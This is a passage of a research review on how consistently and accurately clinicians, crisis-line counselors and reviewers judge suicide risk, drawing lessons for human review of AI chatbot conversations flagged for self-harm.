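A Finnish study, *Detecting suicidality among adolescent outpatients* (Holi, Pelkonen and colleagues, 2008), compared routine assessments with a more systematic method in 218 adolescents aged 13 to 19 with depressive disorders. After brief training, the adolescents' own clinicians asked them whether they had thought of killing themselves and whether they had attempted suicide, then sorted them into three groups: no suicidal thoughts, suicidal thoughts only, or suicidal or self-harming acts. Separately, trained raters assessed the same adolescents with a longer diagnostic interview. The two assessments usually took place within about a week of each other, and both covered the preceding two weeks.

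The two methods agreed on the group for 70% of the adolescents. Holi and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.335, weighted so that a two-step disagreement counts more than a one-step disagreement. The unweighted kappa, calculated from their published counts, is 0.29.

| Clinician's group | Interview: no suicidal thoughts | Interview: thoughts only | Interview: acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No suicidal thoughts | 133 | 15 | 15 |
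| Thoughts only | 22 | 16 | 12 |
| Acts | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The worst results are in the last column. The structured interviews identified 30 adolescents with recent suicidal or self-harming acts, but the clinicians put only 3 of them in that group and 15 in the lowest group.

Some of this disagreement reflects different rules more than poor judgment. In 21 of the 27 missed cases, the adolescent had self-harmed, and 13 of these cases involved no suicidal act. The clinicians were told to count self-harm, but neither of their two questions was about it. They also counted occasional suicidal thoughts that were too mild to qualify under the structured interview.

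Clinical records and the structured interview agreed far better on whether an adolescent had ever carried out a suicidal or self-harming act (kappa 0.79). They still differed on 22 adolescents, with 100 cases in the records and 78 in the interview. So the structured interview also missed cases, and a difference between it and the clinician doesn't prove that the clinician was wrong.

### Whether structure helps

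Holi and colleagues recommended wider use of structured scales, and there is some evidence that people who use them agree closely. Stangeland, Hanssen-Bauer and Siqveland (2025), in *Testing the psychometric properties of the risk-rescue rating scale*, gave clinicians at a Norwegian adolescent clinic half an hour of instruction on two scales for describing suicide attempts. The clinicians then watched and scored five role-played interviews. Among the 28 who scored all five, the intraclass correlation was 0.93 for one scale and 0.94 for the other.

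These clinicians were describing an attempt that had already happened, which is easier than judging what someone might do next. The choice of cases also raised the measured agreement, because the researchers deliberately covered the full range of severity. On the risk-rescue scale, which runs from 16 to 83, the average scores for the five cases ranged from 17 to 80. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that the same clinicians' scores on only the three middle cases would give an intraclass correlation of about 0.6 instead of 0.93.

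The individual items on the two scales give a better idea of what kind of structure works. The risk-rescue scale relies on observable facts, such as the treatment needed afterward, and agreement on its ten items ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The Suicide Intent Scale relies more on the patient's own account, and agreement on its items ranged from 0.34 to 0.87. Together with the Finnish result on lifetime acts, this suggests that a review form should ask whether the user described a specific act or preparation before it asks how dangerous the situation seems.

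Clinicians may agree less once a tool becomes part of their normal work. The START:AV (Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability: Adolescent Version) guides an evaluator through about two dozen features of a young person's life, such as impulsivity and peer relationships. The evaluator then rates the risk of eight outcomes, including suicide and violence, as low, moderate or high. *Taking "the boss" into the real world* (De Beuf, de Ruiter and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 forms that staff at a Dutch secure youth facility had completed to guide treatment. Trained research assistants independently rated the same adolescents.

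Agreement on items and total scores was lower than in earlier research settings, but agreement on most final risk judgments was moderate to good. The detailed figures in De Beuf and colleagues' validation study come from 30 of these cases:

| What the evaluators rated | Intraclass correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Final judgment: suicide | 0.86 |
| Final judgment: self-injury | 0.83 |
| Final judgment: violence | 0.62 |
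| Total score: vulnerabilities | 0.46 |
| Total score: strengths | 0.29 |

In two earlier studies, where researchers made all the ratings, agreement on the total scores had been between 0.82 and 0.92. De Beuf, de Ruiter and colleagues list several likely reasons why agreement drops in ordinary practice. Staff there have more varied training, gather their own information, face pressure from their organization and have feelings about the patient. They also know that nobody is checking their ratings.

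The high agreement on the suicide judgments is odd because the evaluators disagreed on the total scores that were supposed to inform them. In the full validation sample of 106 adolescents, the suicide judgments had almost no correlation with either total score but a much stronger association with whether the adolescent had a history of suicidal behavior. The evaluators may have agreed mainly because they read about the same past events in the same files. If so, a single question about that history might have produced much of the agreement without the rest of the form.

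The study also had no comparison group that judged the adolescents without the tool, so it can't show that the START:AV raised agreement. Because 85% of the full sample received a low rating for suicide risk, a handful of adolescents probably determined the result.

Tools for assessing the risk of violence show similar patterns. In *Interrater reliability of the violence risk assessment checklist for youth*, staff who read vignettes had excellent agreement on the overall level of risk but almost none on one of the twelve items. *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool* reports an intraclass correlation of 0.81 for final judgments of 30 cases made with a tool for assessing violent extremism. Raters agreed well on overall judgments with two quite different tools, which is encouraging, but these figures alone don't show how much of the agreement came from the tools.

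Clinicians can also disagree when they use the same scale. The participants who interviewed Karolina and Margaret completed three established scales after making their decisions. *An Ecological Model for High-Risk Professional Decision-Making in Mental Health* (Regehr, Enosh and Bosk, 2021) describes their scores as highly variable, although everyone had met the same two patients. Participants who gave higher scores were more likely to recommend hospital. This may mean that they based their decisions on the usual clinical signs, but they might also have scored the scales to fit a decision they had already made.

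An organization's rules affect how much a tool changes workers' decisions. Regehr, Enosh and Bosk describe two American states that used the same tool to assess the risk of child maltreatment. In one, the score was only supposed to inform decisions, and few workers used it meaningfully. In the other, the score determined the next step, and most workers said they often had to take actions they strongly disagreed with. The second policy should make decisions more consistent, but if the tool is wrong about a kind of case, workers will all make the same mistake.

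### Whether fewer categories help

Reviewers could also agree more if they had fewer answers to choose from. *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* (Holley, Daly and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea on 125 journal entries that an AI model had written to resemble those of real patients. Five clinicians sorted the entries into no, low, moderate or high risk, taking an average of 21 seconds per entry. Their exact agreement was 56%, with a kappa of 0.54. The task is fairly close to reviewing a flagged conversation, since the clinicians had only the text and could not question the writer.

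The researchers then combined no and low risk into "do not intervene", and moderate and high risk into "intervene". A group of five older OpenAI models matched the clinicians' consensus on 66% of entries with four categories and 92% with two, where kappa was 0.84.

These figures compare AI models with the clinicians' combined view, not clinicians with each other. A consensus hides individual differences, so two clinicians could agree less than 92% of the time, even with only two categories.

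Some improvement in agreement was inevitable, because merging categories can remove disagreements but never add any. Checking whether kappa also rises tests whether the gain goes beyond this effect. The Finnish study is a useful comparison because its three groups can be merged in two ways. Several of the kappas below are calculated from the published counts.

| Comparison | Answers available | Raw agreement | Kappa |
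| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holley and colleagues: AI models and clinicians' consensus | Four risk levels | 66% | 0.54 |
| | Intervene or not | 92% | 0.84 |
| Holi and colleagues: clinicians and structured interview | Three groups | 70% | 0.29 |
| | Any suicidal thoughts or acts, or none | 76% | 0.38 |
| | Any acts, or none | 87% | 0.14 |

(Holi and colleagues give 0.40 for the comparison of any suicidality with none. That matches their counts only if thoughts of death are included as suicidal thoughts.)

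The last row shows how merging can mislead. Agreement rises to 87% only because both methods put most adolescents in the "no acts" group, and kappa falls by half. If a company reported only the 87%, readers would not learn that the clinicians missed 27 of 30 cases.

The gain in the journal-entry study passes this test. Merging raised chance agreement from about 25% to 51%, but actual agreement rose further. The number of entries on which the models and the consensus differed fell from 43 to 10. Many of the other 33 were probably disagreements between no risk and low risk, since the models used "no risk" much less often than the clinicians did. If neither rating leads to an alert, that disagreement doesn't matter. Ordinary kappa counts such near misses as complete disagreements, so part of the rise from 0.54 to 0.84 comes from no longer penalizing them.

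But the two-way question is easier only when most cases are far from the dividing line. Karolina and Margaret's interviewers also had just two options, and they were sharply divided. In the journal-entry study, the models matched the consensus on every entry the clinicians felt most confident about, but on only 83% of those they felt least confident about. Merging the categories still leaves the disagreements about whether to act, which a second reviewer would need to settle.

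The clinicians in the journal-entry study also rated risk without deciding whether to intervene, and the researchers drew the line between low and moderate risk afterward. Berman and colleagues found a mismatch between risk ratings and treatment decisions similar to the one in the earlier study of crisis clinicians. A better test would therefore ask each clinician "Would you alert someone?" and compare the individual answers.

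Confidence was more useful here than in the interviews with Karolina and Margaret. The clinicians' kappa was 0.12 on the 42 entries where their average confidence was lowest, 0.63 on the 62 with middling confidence, and a perfect 1.0 on the 21 with the highest. The two results are compatible because average confidence across several people can identify a hard case, even though each person's confidence doesn't show who is right when they disagree. A company with one reviewer per case can't calculate that average.

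### What vignettes leave out

Most of these studies used vignettes about invented patients, in which the writer had already chosen the facts that matter and put them on one page. A real conversation with a chatbot might run for hours and mix a suicidal remark with homework, fiction and jokes. Two reviewers could disagree simply because only one noticed the remark.

Nobody gets hurt if a participant misjudges a vignette, and no family receives a frightening message by mistake. Fear of either outcome could make real reviewers more careful, or it could make them disagree more if some worry more about missed cases and others about false alarms. Vignettes also leave out the patient's voice and face, which is a serious omission for a psychiatrist but a smaller one for someone who reviews text.

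The mix of cases is a less obvious problem. Researchers usually include many high-risk vignettes, whereas a reviewer's queue is mostly false alarms. Two reviewers might each catch 80% of dangerous cases and correctly dismiss 90% of harmless ones, like the reviewer in the earlier example. If they make their mistakes independently, they would agree 75% of the time on a test set in which half the cases are dangerous, with a kappa of 0.49. On the earlier example's queue, in which 8.3% of cases are dangerous, they would agree 81% of the time, but kappa would be only 0.28. Both would escalate about a quarter of the cases that at least one of them escalated. Their skill is the same in both settings, so a good kappa on a balanced set of vignettes doesn't guarantee a good one on a real queue.

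### The CARE trial

None of the studies above randomly assigned people to judge suicide risk with or without a structured tool, which would be the best way to find out whether the tool improves agreement. Torino, Delvecchio and colleagues plan to do this in the CARE study. Their protocol, *Comparing structured versus unstructured suicide risk assessment* (March 2026), sets a target of at least 500 participants in ten groups, from psychiatrists and nurses to members of the public with no clinical background.

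Each participant will rate six vignettes, two each at low, moderate and high risk, from a pool of 18 that Kolochowski and colleagues used. Half will first spend about five minutes reading a page of training. The page defines terms such as suicidal ideation and explains the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a widely used set of six screening questions that produce a rating of low, moderate or high. The other half will rely on their own impressions or experience. The researchers will measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

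Five minutes is about as much training as a busy organization could be sure of giving everyone, so the result will have practical value. But the participants who get the training also get the scale, so the trial can't separate the two effects. If the trained group agrees more, the definitions may have helped, or the scale's rules may have led them from the same facts to the same answer.

The two groups will also answer in different formats. Participants with the scale will choose from three categories, while the untrained group will give a number from 1 to 9, which the researchers will convert into three categories. Someone who thinks a patient is moderately dangerous might write 6 or 7, but the conversion counts 6 as moderate and 7 as high. This could create disagreement in the untrained group even when its members see the patient the same way. Torino and colleagues plan to repeat the analysis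 with different cutoffs, which should show how much the conversion matters, but giving both groups the same three options would have avoided the problem.

Two weeks later, participants will rate six more vignettes from the same pool. The researchers chose different cases so that participants could not just remember their earlier answers. The follow-up can therefore show whether someone has become stricter or more lenient overall, but not whether they would judge the same patient the same way twice.

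## How consistently crisis-line counselors assess danger

Crisis-line counseling is the job most like reviewing AI risk flags. Counselors decide quickly, and mostly from words alone, whether a stranger is in danger, and they can send help to someone who has refused it. Two counselors could differ in whether they ask about suicide, how they rate the answer, and what they do next. Studies that use vignettes can't show differences in whether counselors ask, because the vignettes supply the facts.

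### Whether counselors ask about suicide

In 2003 and 2004, Mishara and colleagues listened silently to calls at 14 American crisis centers. (These are the calls that included 33 suicide attempts in progress.) In *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (2007), they concluded from 2,611 calls that centers "vary greatly" in the kind and quality of help they give.

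Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues (2007), in *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers*, gave figures on risk assessment from 1,431 of the monitored calls:

- Counselors did not ask 723 callers, or 51%, about suicide.
- In 474 calls, the counselor asked about suicide or the caller reported suicidal thoughts. In 46% of these, the counselor asked nothing about the means.
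- In 159 calls, the counselor knew that the caller was considering suicide and had decided how. Counselors asked only 30 of these callers whether an attempt was already in progress.
- Counselors asked only 104 callers about past attempts.

Many of the 723 callers were probably in no danger. Only about a quarter of callers to the Lifeline, the network that became 988 in 2022, are suicidal, according to *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*. But a counselor can't tell which callers are suicidal without asking. The centers' directors required fuller assessments than these, so most of the gaps came from counselors skipping a step rather than disagreeing about hard cases.

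In *Characteristics and Proximal Outcomes of Calls Made to Suicide Crisis Hotlines*, Ramchand, Jaycox and colleagues (2016) monitored 241 calls to 10 California hotlines and found large differences between them. The hotlines had similar callers with similar concerns, yet the share of callers at risk of suicide ranged from 3% to 57%. How often counselors asked about current risk, past suicidal thoughts and past attempts also varied considerably. These two results may be connected, because someone listening in often won't learn that a caller is suicidal unless the counselor asks. With an average of only 24 calls per hotline, chance probably explains some of the range too.

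The 2003–2004 results prompted the Lifeline to write standards for assessing suicide risk, which it expected every center to follow by September 2007. Researchers were then able to observe counselors working under these standards during a trial of ASIST (Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training), a course sold by the company LivingWorks. They randomly assigned 17 Lifeline centers to take the course or wait for it, with the waiting centers serving as a comparison, and monitored 1,507 calls in 2008 and 2009. According to LivingWorks (2016), the monitors did not know which training a counselor had received, and the counselors did not know that anyone was listening.

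SPRC's *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014) reports that callers who spoke to ASIST-trained counselors were more likely to end the call feeling less depressed, less suicidal and more hopeful. But the trained counselors were no more likely than others to ask about past attempts or current plans, and both groups left out risk assessment too often. A company could easily give its reviewers a good course, see them improve in some other way, and wrongly assume that their risk judgments had improved too.

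LivingWorks adds that counselors' risk questions had no significant correlation with how callers felt afterward. This is a weak argument against asking them, because counselors ask these questions to find people who need urgent help, and a caller's mood at the end of the call doesn't measure whether they succeeded.

Counselors' own attitudes may explain part of the variation. *Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers* reports a survey of counselors at another telephone emergency service, in which 26% said they never asked concrete questions about suicide or asked only if the caller raised it. That service did not require them to ask. Counselors who felt well informed about suicide, or who attached less stigma to depression, said they asked more readily.

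The 988 Lifeline now recommends raising suicide within roughly the first five minutes of a call or the first five to seven messages of a chat. Text services have also had trouble raising it. Guidelines call for at least three questions about suicide risk, but crisis services vary greatly in how consistently they follow them, according to *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*.

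### How they rate the answer

Researchers know much less about the second step. None of these monitoring studies had two counselors rate the same caller, so they have no measure of agreement comparable to the kappas from vignette research.

One study compared counselors' ratings with what callers said later. Staff at eight centers had classed 1,617 callers as in crisis but not suicidal, and researchers interviewed 801 of them about three weeks afterward. Joiner and colleagues report that 52 of the 801 (6.5%) said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they called, and 27 of those said they had told the counselor. Unless those 27 callers misremembered the conversation, their counselors heard about the suicidal thoughts and still classed them as nonsuicidal.

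The abstract of that study, *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1*, gives a higher figure of nearly 12%, but this includes people whose suicidal thoughts began after the call. Only half of the original callers took part in the follow-up, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

For *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, Madelyn Gould of Columbia University and colleagues asked counselors at eight centers to fill in a form after every call in which they judged the caller to be at imminent risk. The researchers left "imminent risk" undefined to see how counselors used the term. Over nine months in 2012, 132 counselors returned 491 forms.

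According to the forms, 92% of the callers had expressed an intent to die and 93% had a plan. The researchers sorted the calls into four profiles based on the caller's risk factors, reasons for living and engagement with the counselor. The mix of profiles did not differ detectably between centers, or between counselors with different backgrounds. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that centers applied the label to similar callers.

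It doesn't show that they applied the same threshold, though, because the forms covered only calls that a counselor had already judged to involve imminent danger. A center that missed half of its most dangerous callers could have produced the same mix as one that missed none. An AI company would have the same problem if it studied only the cases its reviewers escalated.

Crisis Text Line, an American text-message service, gives its counselors a more definite procedure. According to *Text Psychometrics*, they ask in order about suicidal thoughts, plans, access to means, and whether the person expects to act within 48 hours. A counselor who finds a high risk brings in a supervisor, who considers whether the texter is in immediate danger and unable to calm down or make a safety plan. The supervisor may then contact emergency services.

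The 48-hour limit is much easier to apply than the Lifeline's "very near future", and the supervisor makes a second judgment before anyone sends help. It is unclear whether this makes ratings more consistent. Researchers have used Crisis Text Line's records to train software that detects risk, but there seems to be no study comparing the service's counselors' ratings with texters' own later reports. The closest substitute is the telephone follow-up from 2003 and 2004.

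### What they do about it

The Lifeline distinguishes *active engagement* from *active rescue*. In active engagement, the counselor gets the caller to agree to something that will keep them safe, such as following a safety plan, letting a friend stay with them or going to a hospital. Sending an ambulance also counts if the caller agrees to it. Active rescue means sending help or involving somebody else without the caller's consent.

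Counselors must first try to engage the person and choose the least invasive option that will keep them safe. They turn to active rescue if a person at imminent risk still can't or won't act to protect themselves, or if an attempt is already in progress. Under the policy, active rescue is a last resort because it can be traumatic and stigmatizing, and may discourage people from seeking help again.

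Gould and colleagues' forms show how counselors applied these rules:

| Outcome | All 491 imminent-risk calls | 99 calls with an attempt in progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency services, with the caller's agreement | 19.1% | 30.3% |
| Emergency services, without it | 24.6% | 47.5% |
| Risk fell enough that rescue was unnecessary | 39.1% | 10.1% |

(The remaining calls mostly ended with less invasive measures.)

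Counselors sent emergency services in 77% of the calls with an attempt in progress, compared with 38% in Gould's earlier study, which predated the Lifeline's policy. The policy probably helped, but the two studies covered different periods and used different methods, and the later one relied on counselors' reports of their own actions.

The clearest evidence of differences between centers is old. It comes from the Lifeline's review of 42,242 calls to four centers in 2007, which Drapeau quotes. One center sent emergency services in 0.5% of calls and another in 8.5%. The second center may have had more callers in acute danger, but the Lifeline concluded that centers differed substantially in how they defined imminent risk or responded to it.

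Newer figures are mostly averages. In Drapeau's data for fiscal years 2020 to 2023, centers that reported on imminent risk sent emergency services in 2.0% of nearly two million calls, and the Lifeline's national back-up centers did so in 1.7%. Involuntary dispatches equaled 24.8% of imminent-risk calls at the first group and 19.2% at the back-up centers. The last two percentages are shaky because centers counted dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately, so some dispatches may have involved callers not classed as being at imminent risk.

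In 2025, responders on Idaho's 988 line contacted the police in about 1% of cases, according to Boise State Public Radio (2025). NRI's *Behavioral Health Crisis System Outcomes and Information Technology, 2025* (2025), which draws on profiles of state crisis systems, gives a median of 1% for contacts that lead to a police dispatch. We can't tell from either figure how much individual centers differ, and they could easily vary as widely as they did in 2007 even with a median of 1%. According to CBS News, Vibrant, which runs 988, has been working with the federal government on a national reporting standard. Such a standard might eventually allow a proper comparison between centers.

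Some of the variation comes from local policy. *The 2023 CrisisCrowd Crisis Counselor Survey* (Fichter, 2024) collected accounts from close to 50 counselors at nearly a tenth of American centers. Some had practiced on dozens of real calls or chats before taking their own, while others found their training inadequate. KFF Health News' *988-hotline counselors air concerns* (2024) reported that centers also had different policies on whether to tell callers that the police were coming. Counselors chose whether to take part in the survey, so it can show that these differences exist but not how common they are.

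### Volunteers and paid staff

In Gould and colleagues' study, volunteers also used active rescue more often than paid staff, in 43% of their imminent-risk calls compared with 24%. The two groups' callers had no detectable difference in risk profile, so the gap probably comes from how the counselors responded. ASIST training made no detectable difference (28% with it, 29% without), but so few counselors lacked it that the study could have missed an effect.

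Volunteers answered calls for an average of 6.6 hours a week, and paid staff for 28.5. Each extra weekly hour was associated with 2% lower odds of active rescue, but the researchers could not separate the effect of practice from that of being a volunteer. Practice might give counselors more confidence and more ways to help, or it might make them too comfortable with danger. The researchers couldn't tell which, because nobody knew which callers had needed rescue.

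The paid counselors may have escalated less because they were better at persuading callers to accept help. AI reviewers never get to use that skill, so full-time reviewers may not escalate less than part-time ones.

### Sending help without consent

The argument for active rescue is most convincing when an attempt is already in progress. The person may soon be unable to ask for help, and contacting a crisis line suggests that part of them wants to live. RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* notes that emergency workers may save a caller's life in these situations, but also that no study has shown that hotlines lower suicide rates.

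The 2012 data include 121 active rescues, calls in which counselors sent emergency services without consent. In 74 of them (61%), the counselor had not recorded an attempt in progress, so the case for rescue depends on the counselor's prediction of what the caller would otherwise have done.

Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) argues for ending all interventions without consent and directing public money to crisis care that requires the person's agreement. Trans Lifeline runs a peer-support phone line, and its report draws mainly on the experiences of people who had sought help. A central worry for critics is who responds in person. Mad in America, a webzine critical of mainstream psychiatry, points out that emergency calls about emotional distress can lead to deadly encounters with the police. A visit can also end in an unwanted hospital stay.

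Fear of a visit may also keep people from calling. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that contacting 988 would bring the police, and 40% worried about being forced to go to a hospital. These fears are far out of proportion to the average risk, since only about 2% of calls lead to any dispatch. But it is hard to reassure people with that average, because the risk is much higher for callers who say they intend to die, the people the line most needs to reach. The poll measured only worry, so it can't show how many people decided not to call.

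For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (2025), Gould interviewed 437 suicidal adults who had called 12 Lifeline centers in 2020 and 2021. Of these, 88% said the call had stopped them from killing themselves, according to Psychiatric News' *Majority of Callers Say 988 Lifeline Saved Their Lives* (2025). In the 2003–2004 research, only 11.6% of suicidal callers said something similar, but they were answering an open question about what had been helpful and had to raise it themselves. Both results are evidence that the conversation helps, but they don't isolate the value of sending police or an ambulance to someone who said no.

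Answering that question would require following up people who received an active rescue and similar people who didn't. Gould and colleagues wrote that they had no ethical or feasible way to get consent for a follow-up from callers at imminent risk. For now, the evidence reasonably supports rescue during an attempt but offers very little guidance for the other 61%. It also suggests first seeking the caller's agreement to a safety measure. In the 192 calls where the risk fell enough to make rescue unnecessary, 98% of callers agreed to a measure other than rescue.

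### Reading about a person instead of talking to them

A counselor's job also differs most from an AI company reviewer's in those 192 calls. Each caller was at imminent risk for at least part of the conversation, and the counselor lowered that risk by talking with them. A reviewer who read a transcript up to the most dangerous point could only have escalated or dismissed the case.

A reviewer also can't ask a follow-up question. Gould and colleagues' four profiles give some idea of how much this matters:

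| Profile | Share of calls | Caller engaged with the counselor | Attempt in progress | Active rescue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest risk, most engaged | 21% | 97% | 4% | 9% |
| High risk, fairly engaged | 49% | 72% | 22% | 32% |
| Moderate to high risk, less engaged | 18% | 62% | 26% | 33% |
| Highest risk, least engaged | 11% | 36% | 36% | 36% |

For callers in the last group, counselors answered "don't know" to most questions about hopelessness, loneliness and other signs of suicidal desire, but they usually knew that the caller intended to die. Across all the calls, counselors used active rescue, which means sending help without the caller's consent, with 54% of callers who engaged little and 18% of those who engaged well. The association held after the researchers accounted for whether an attempt was in progress.

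Reviewers can't question the user. If a transcript contains no suicide plan, the user may not have one, or the chatbot may never have asked. Even crisis-line counselors, who can ask, did not know in nearly 40% of imminent-risk calls whether the caller had attempted suicide before. Review instructions therefore need to cover what to do when a fact is missing. Otherwise one reviewer may treat the gap as reassuring and another as a reason to escalate.

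Calls from worried friends and relatives are a closer comparison, because the person at risk is not on the line. *Third‐party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* (Gould, 2022) examined 172 such calls in which counselors judged the absent person to be at imminent risk. According to Drapeau's summary, somebody contacted emergency services in 58% of them. This was more likely if an attempt was in progress or planned within hours, but also if the counselor was uncertain whether either was true.

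It's less clear that counselors send help more readily overall when the person at risk isn't the caller. Drapeau concludes that they do, but his figures from 163 centers in 2021 show dispatches equal to 48% of third-party imminent-risk calls and 58% of calls from people at risk themselves. The difference in consent was larger. Where centers recorded whether the person agreed, 64% of third-party dispatches were involuntary, compared with 49% of the others. That is partly unavoidable, since it's hard to get consent from someone who isn't on the call.

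Unlike a reviewer, the chatbot can question the user directly. A company could have it ask a fixed set of questions whenever a user mentions suicide, much as Crisis Text Line's counselors do, so that every reviewer would have the same basic facts. Software might follow such a list more reliably than the counselors Mishara and colleagues monitored, but users might not answer honestly, especially if they know that an answer could trigger an alert. Tone also matters, since young adults interviewed for *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* disliked replies from human counselors that felt robotic or generic.

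The consequences of escalation also differ. OpenAI's self-harm alerts go to a parent or a chosen contact, which is usually much milder than a police visit. Lifeline counselors involved a friend, relative or other third party with consent in more than a quarter of imminent-risk calls, and without consent in fewer than 2%. Trusted Contact fits that practice fairly well, because the user has named the person in advance. An alert to the parent of a teenager who objects is closer to an active rescue, because it is sent without consent.

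Sending emergency services also requires knowing where the person is. *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People* reports that helplines for young people needed at least a name and location before they could send help, and that staff sometimes could not act because they lacked these details. In Drapeau's data, dispatches that failed to find the person equaled 8.4% of imminent-risk calls at the reporting centers. A company that alerts a named contact avoids this problem if the contact knows where the user is.

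Reviewers have some advantages over crisis-line counselors. Nobody is waiting on the line, so they can reread a message or ask a colleague before deciding. Two reviewers can also judge the same conversation without either one changing it, which is impossible on a live call. An AI company could therefore directly measure how often two people reading the same words would make the same decision, which hotline researchers have mostly had to infer.

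## Whether judgments of risk are accurate

Suppose two clinicians assess the same 100 patients and both treat tearfulness as the main sign of danger. They rate the same 20 tearful patients as high risk and the other 80 as low, so their kappa is a perfect 1. Over the next year, 10 of the 100 patients attempt suicide, but only one of them had been tearful. The clinicians agreed about every patient but missed nine of the ten who attempted suicide, and picking 20 patients at random would probably have identified more of them.

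If two reviewers give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so two reviewers who disagree on 10% of cases have error rates that average at least 5%. The true rates could be far higher. To measure them, researchers have to record the judgments and later check what happened to the patients.

### Predicting repeat self-harm

In *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm*, Woodford, Spittal and colleagues pooled eight evaluations of how well clinicians predicted, without a scale or checklist, which patients would harm themselves again or attempt suicide. Most of the patients had come to an emergency department. Across 22,499 predictions, the pooled sensitivity was 31% and specificity 85%, so clinicians missed about seven in ten of the patients who went on to harm themselves.

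The risk ratings added little to what the hospital already knew. About 14% of all patients harmed themselves, compared with 22% of those rated high risk and 11% of those rated low risk.

The evaluations drew the line between high and low risk in different places. These five come from British emergency departments:

| Who made the prediction | Rated as high risk | Sensitivity | Specificity | High-risk ratings that proved right |
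| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trainee psychiatrists | 8% | 12% | 93% | 23% |
| Mental health nurses | 11% | 17% | 90% | 25% |
| Mental health staff | 11% | 17% | 90% | 20% |
| Emergency department staff | 20% | 32% | 82% | 21% |
| Mental health staff, with medium risk counted as high | 66% | 85% | 38% | 22% |

Sensitivity rises from 12% to 85% down the table, but the share of high-risk ratings that proved right hardly changes. The clinicians who caught more cases did so mainly by rating more patients as high-risk.

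The third and fourth rows come from the same study. Mental health staff gave half as many high-risk ratings as emergency staff, and the two groups' ratings were correct about equally often. Specialist training may have made mental health staff use the label less often without making them more accurate, though the two groups may also have seen different patients. This is weak evidence that an AI company would gain little accuracy just by hiring clinicians instead of moderators.

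The earlier review queue example assumed a reviewer with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. A reviewer who only matched the pooled clinicians would catch 279 of the 900 dangerous cases instead of 720, and would send about 1,500 false alerts instead of 999. The comparison is rough, since predicting what will happen to a patient over the next year is probably harder than noticing that someone is in danger tonight. But a company would still have to show that its reviewers reach the assumed 80%.

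### Clinicians compared with patients and records

*Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) compared three sources of information about 1,818 adults who came to a Boston emergency department with psychiatric problems. The treating clinicians estimated each patient's chance of attempting suicide within one month and within six months. Patients answered questions on a tablet for about 25 minutes, and an algorithm calculated a risk score from their earlier medical records. An estimated 12.9% of patients attempted suicide within one month and 22.0% within six months.

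The researchers measured accuracy with the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who attempted suicide had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. A perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Source of the prediction | AUC at one month | AUC at six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Medical records | 0.71 | 0.65 |
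| Patients' own answers | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Patients' answers and records | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The gap between clinicians and records could be due to chance, but the patients' answers were clearly better at six months. The clinicians' views added almost nothing to those answers and the records combined. The clinicians also had some help in the first row, which comes from a statistical model that combined their estimates with their confidence and their notes on recent suicidal thoughts.

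The clinicians could have read the same records, but Nock and colleagues suggest that nobody in a busy emergency department can weigh a long medical history as precisely as a model can. They also suggest that patients disclose more to a computer than to a person. This is mildly encouraging for AI companies, because people may tell a chatbot things they would never tell a doctor, which would sometimes give a reviewer better evidence than a clinician has.

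At each follow-up, about a third of the patients did not complete the survey. The researchers adjusted for this and also searched medical records for attempts, but the missing responses could still have affected the results.

*Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) describes a larger study from the same hospital system that suggests where clinicians lose accuracy. Kate Bentley and colleagues examined suicide risk assessments of 89,957 patients by 2,577 clinicians. Each clinician answered a structured set of questions and then rated the patient's risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers also trained models on the clinicians' answers to all 87 items in the assessment.

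| Setting | Patients with an attempt within 90 days | AUC of clinicians' ratings | AUC of the best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outpatient | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The models used what the clinicians themselves had written down. So the clinicians collected useful facts, and then lost some of their value when they boiled them down to a single rating. The models had the advantage of learning from what happened to thousands of other patients, whereas an emergency clinician may never hear how a case ended. (The study counted only attempts that led to an emergency visit with the right diagnostic code, so it missed some.)

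Clinicians judged risk most accurately in outpatients, perhaps because outpatients range from nearly well to in crisis. Emergency department patients are more alike, and most people who are obviously safe have stayed home. The cases in a reviewer's queue are more like emergency department patients, because the detector has already removed the easy ones.

### Judging from the file alone

Reviewers never meet the person, so the most relevant test may be one in which clinicians had only documents. Seven raters read summaries of the last episode of care for 39 psychiatric patients who had died by suicide and 39 matched patients who had not, without being told who had died. They identified the patients who had died about as accurately as they would have by guessing.

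In a second study of the same 78 patients, the raters also received records of the patients' later care. This time they identified some of the suicides, but still misclassified 60% of them as survivors.

This study is close to the fair test that nobody has yet run on the Tumbler Ridge conversations. The raters could not use hindsight, and because half of the patients had died, the rarity of suicide can't explain the result. But the survivors were psychiatric patients too, so the raters had to distinguish between people who may have looked equally ill. They also read what clinicians had chosen to write down, whereas a chatbot transcript contains the person's own words.

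### Predicting violence

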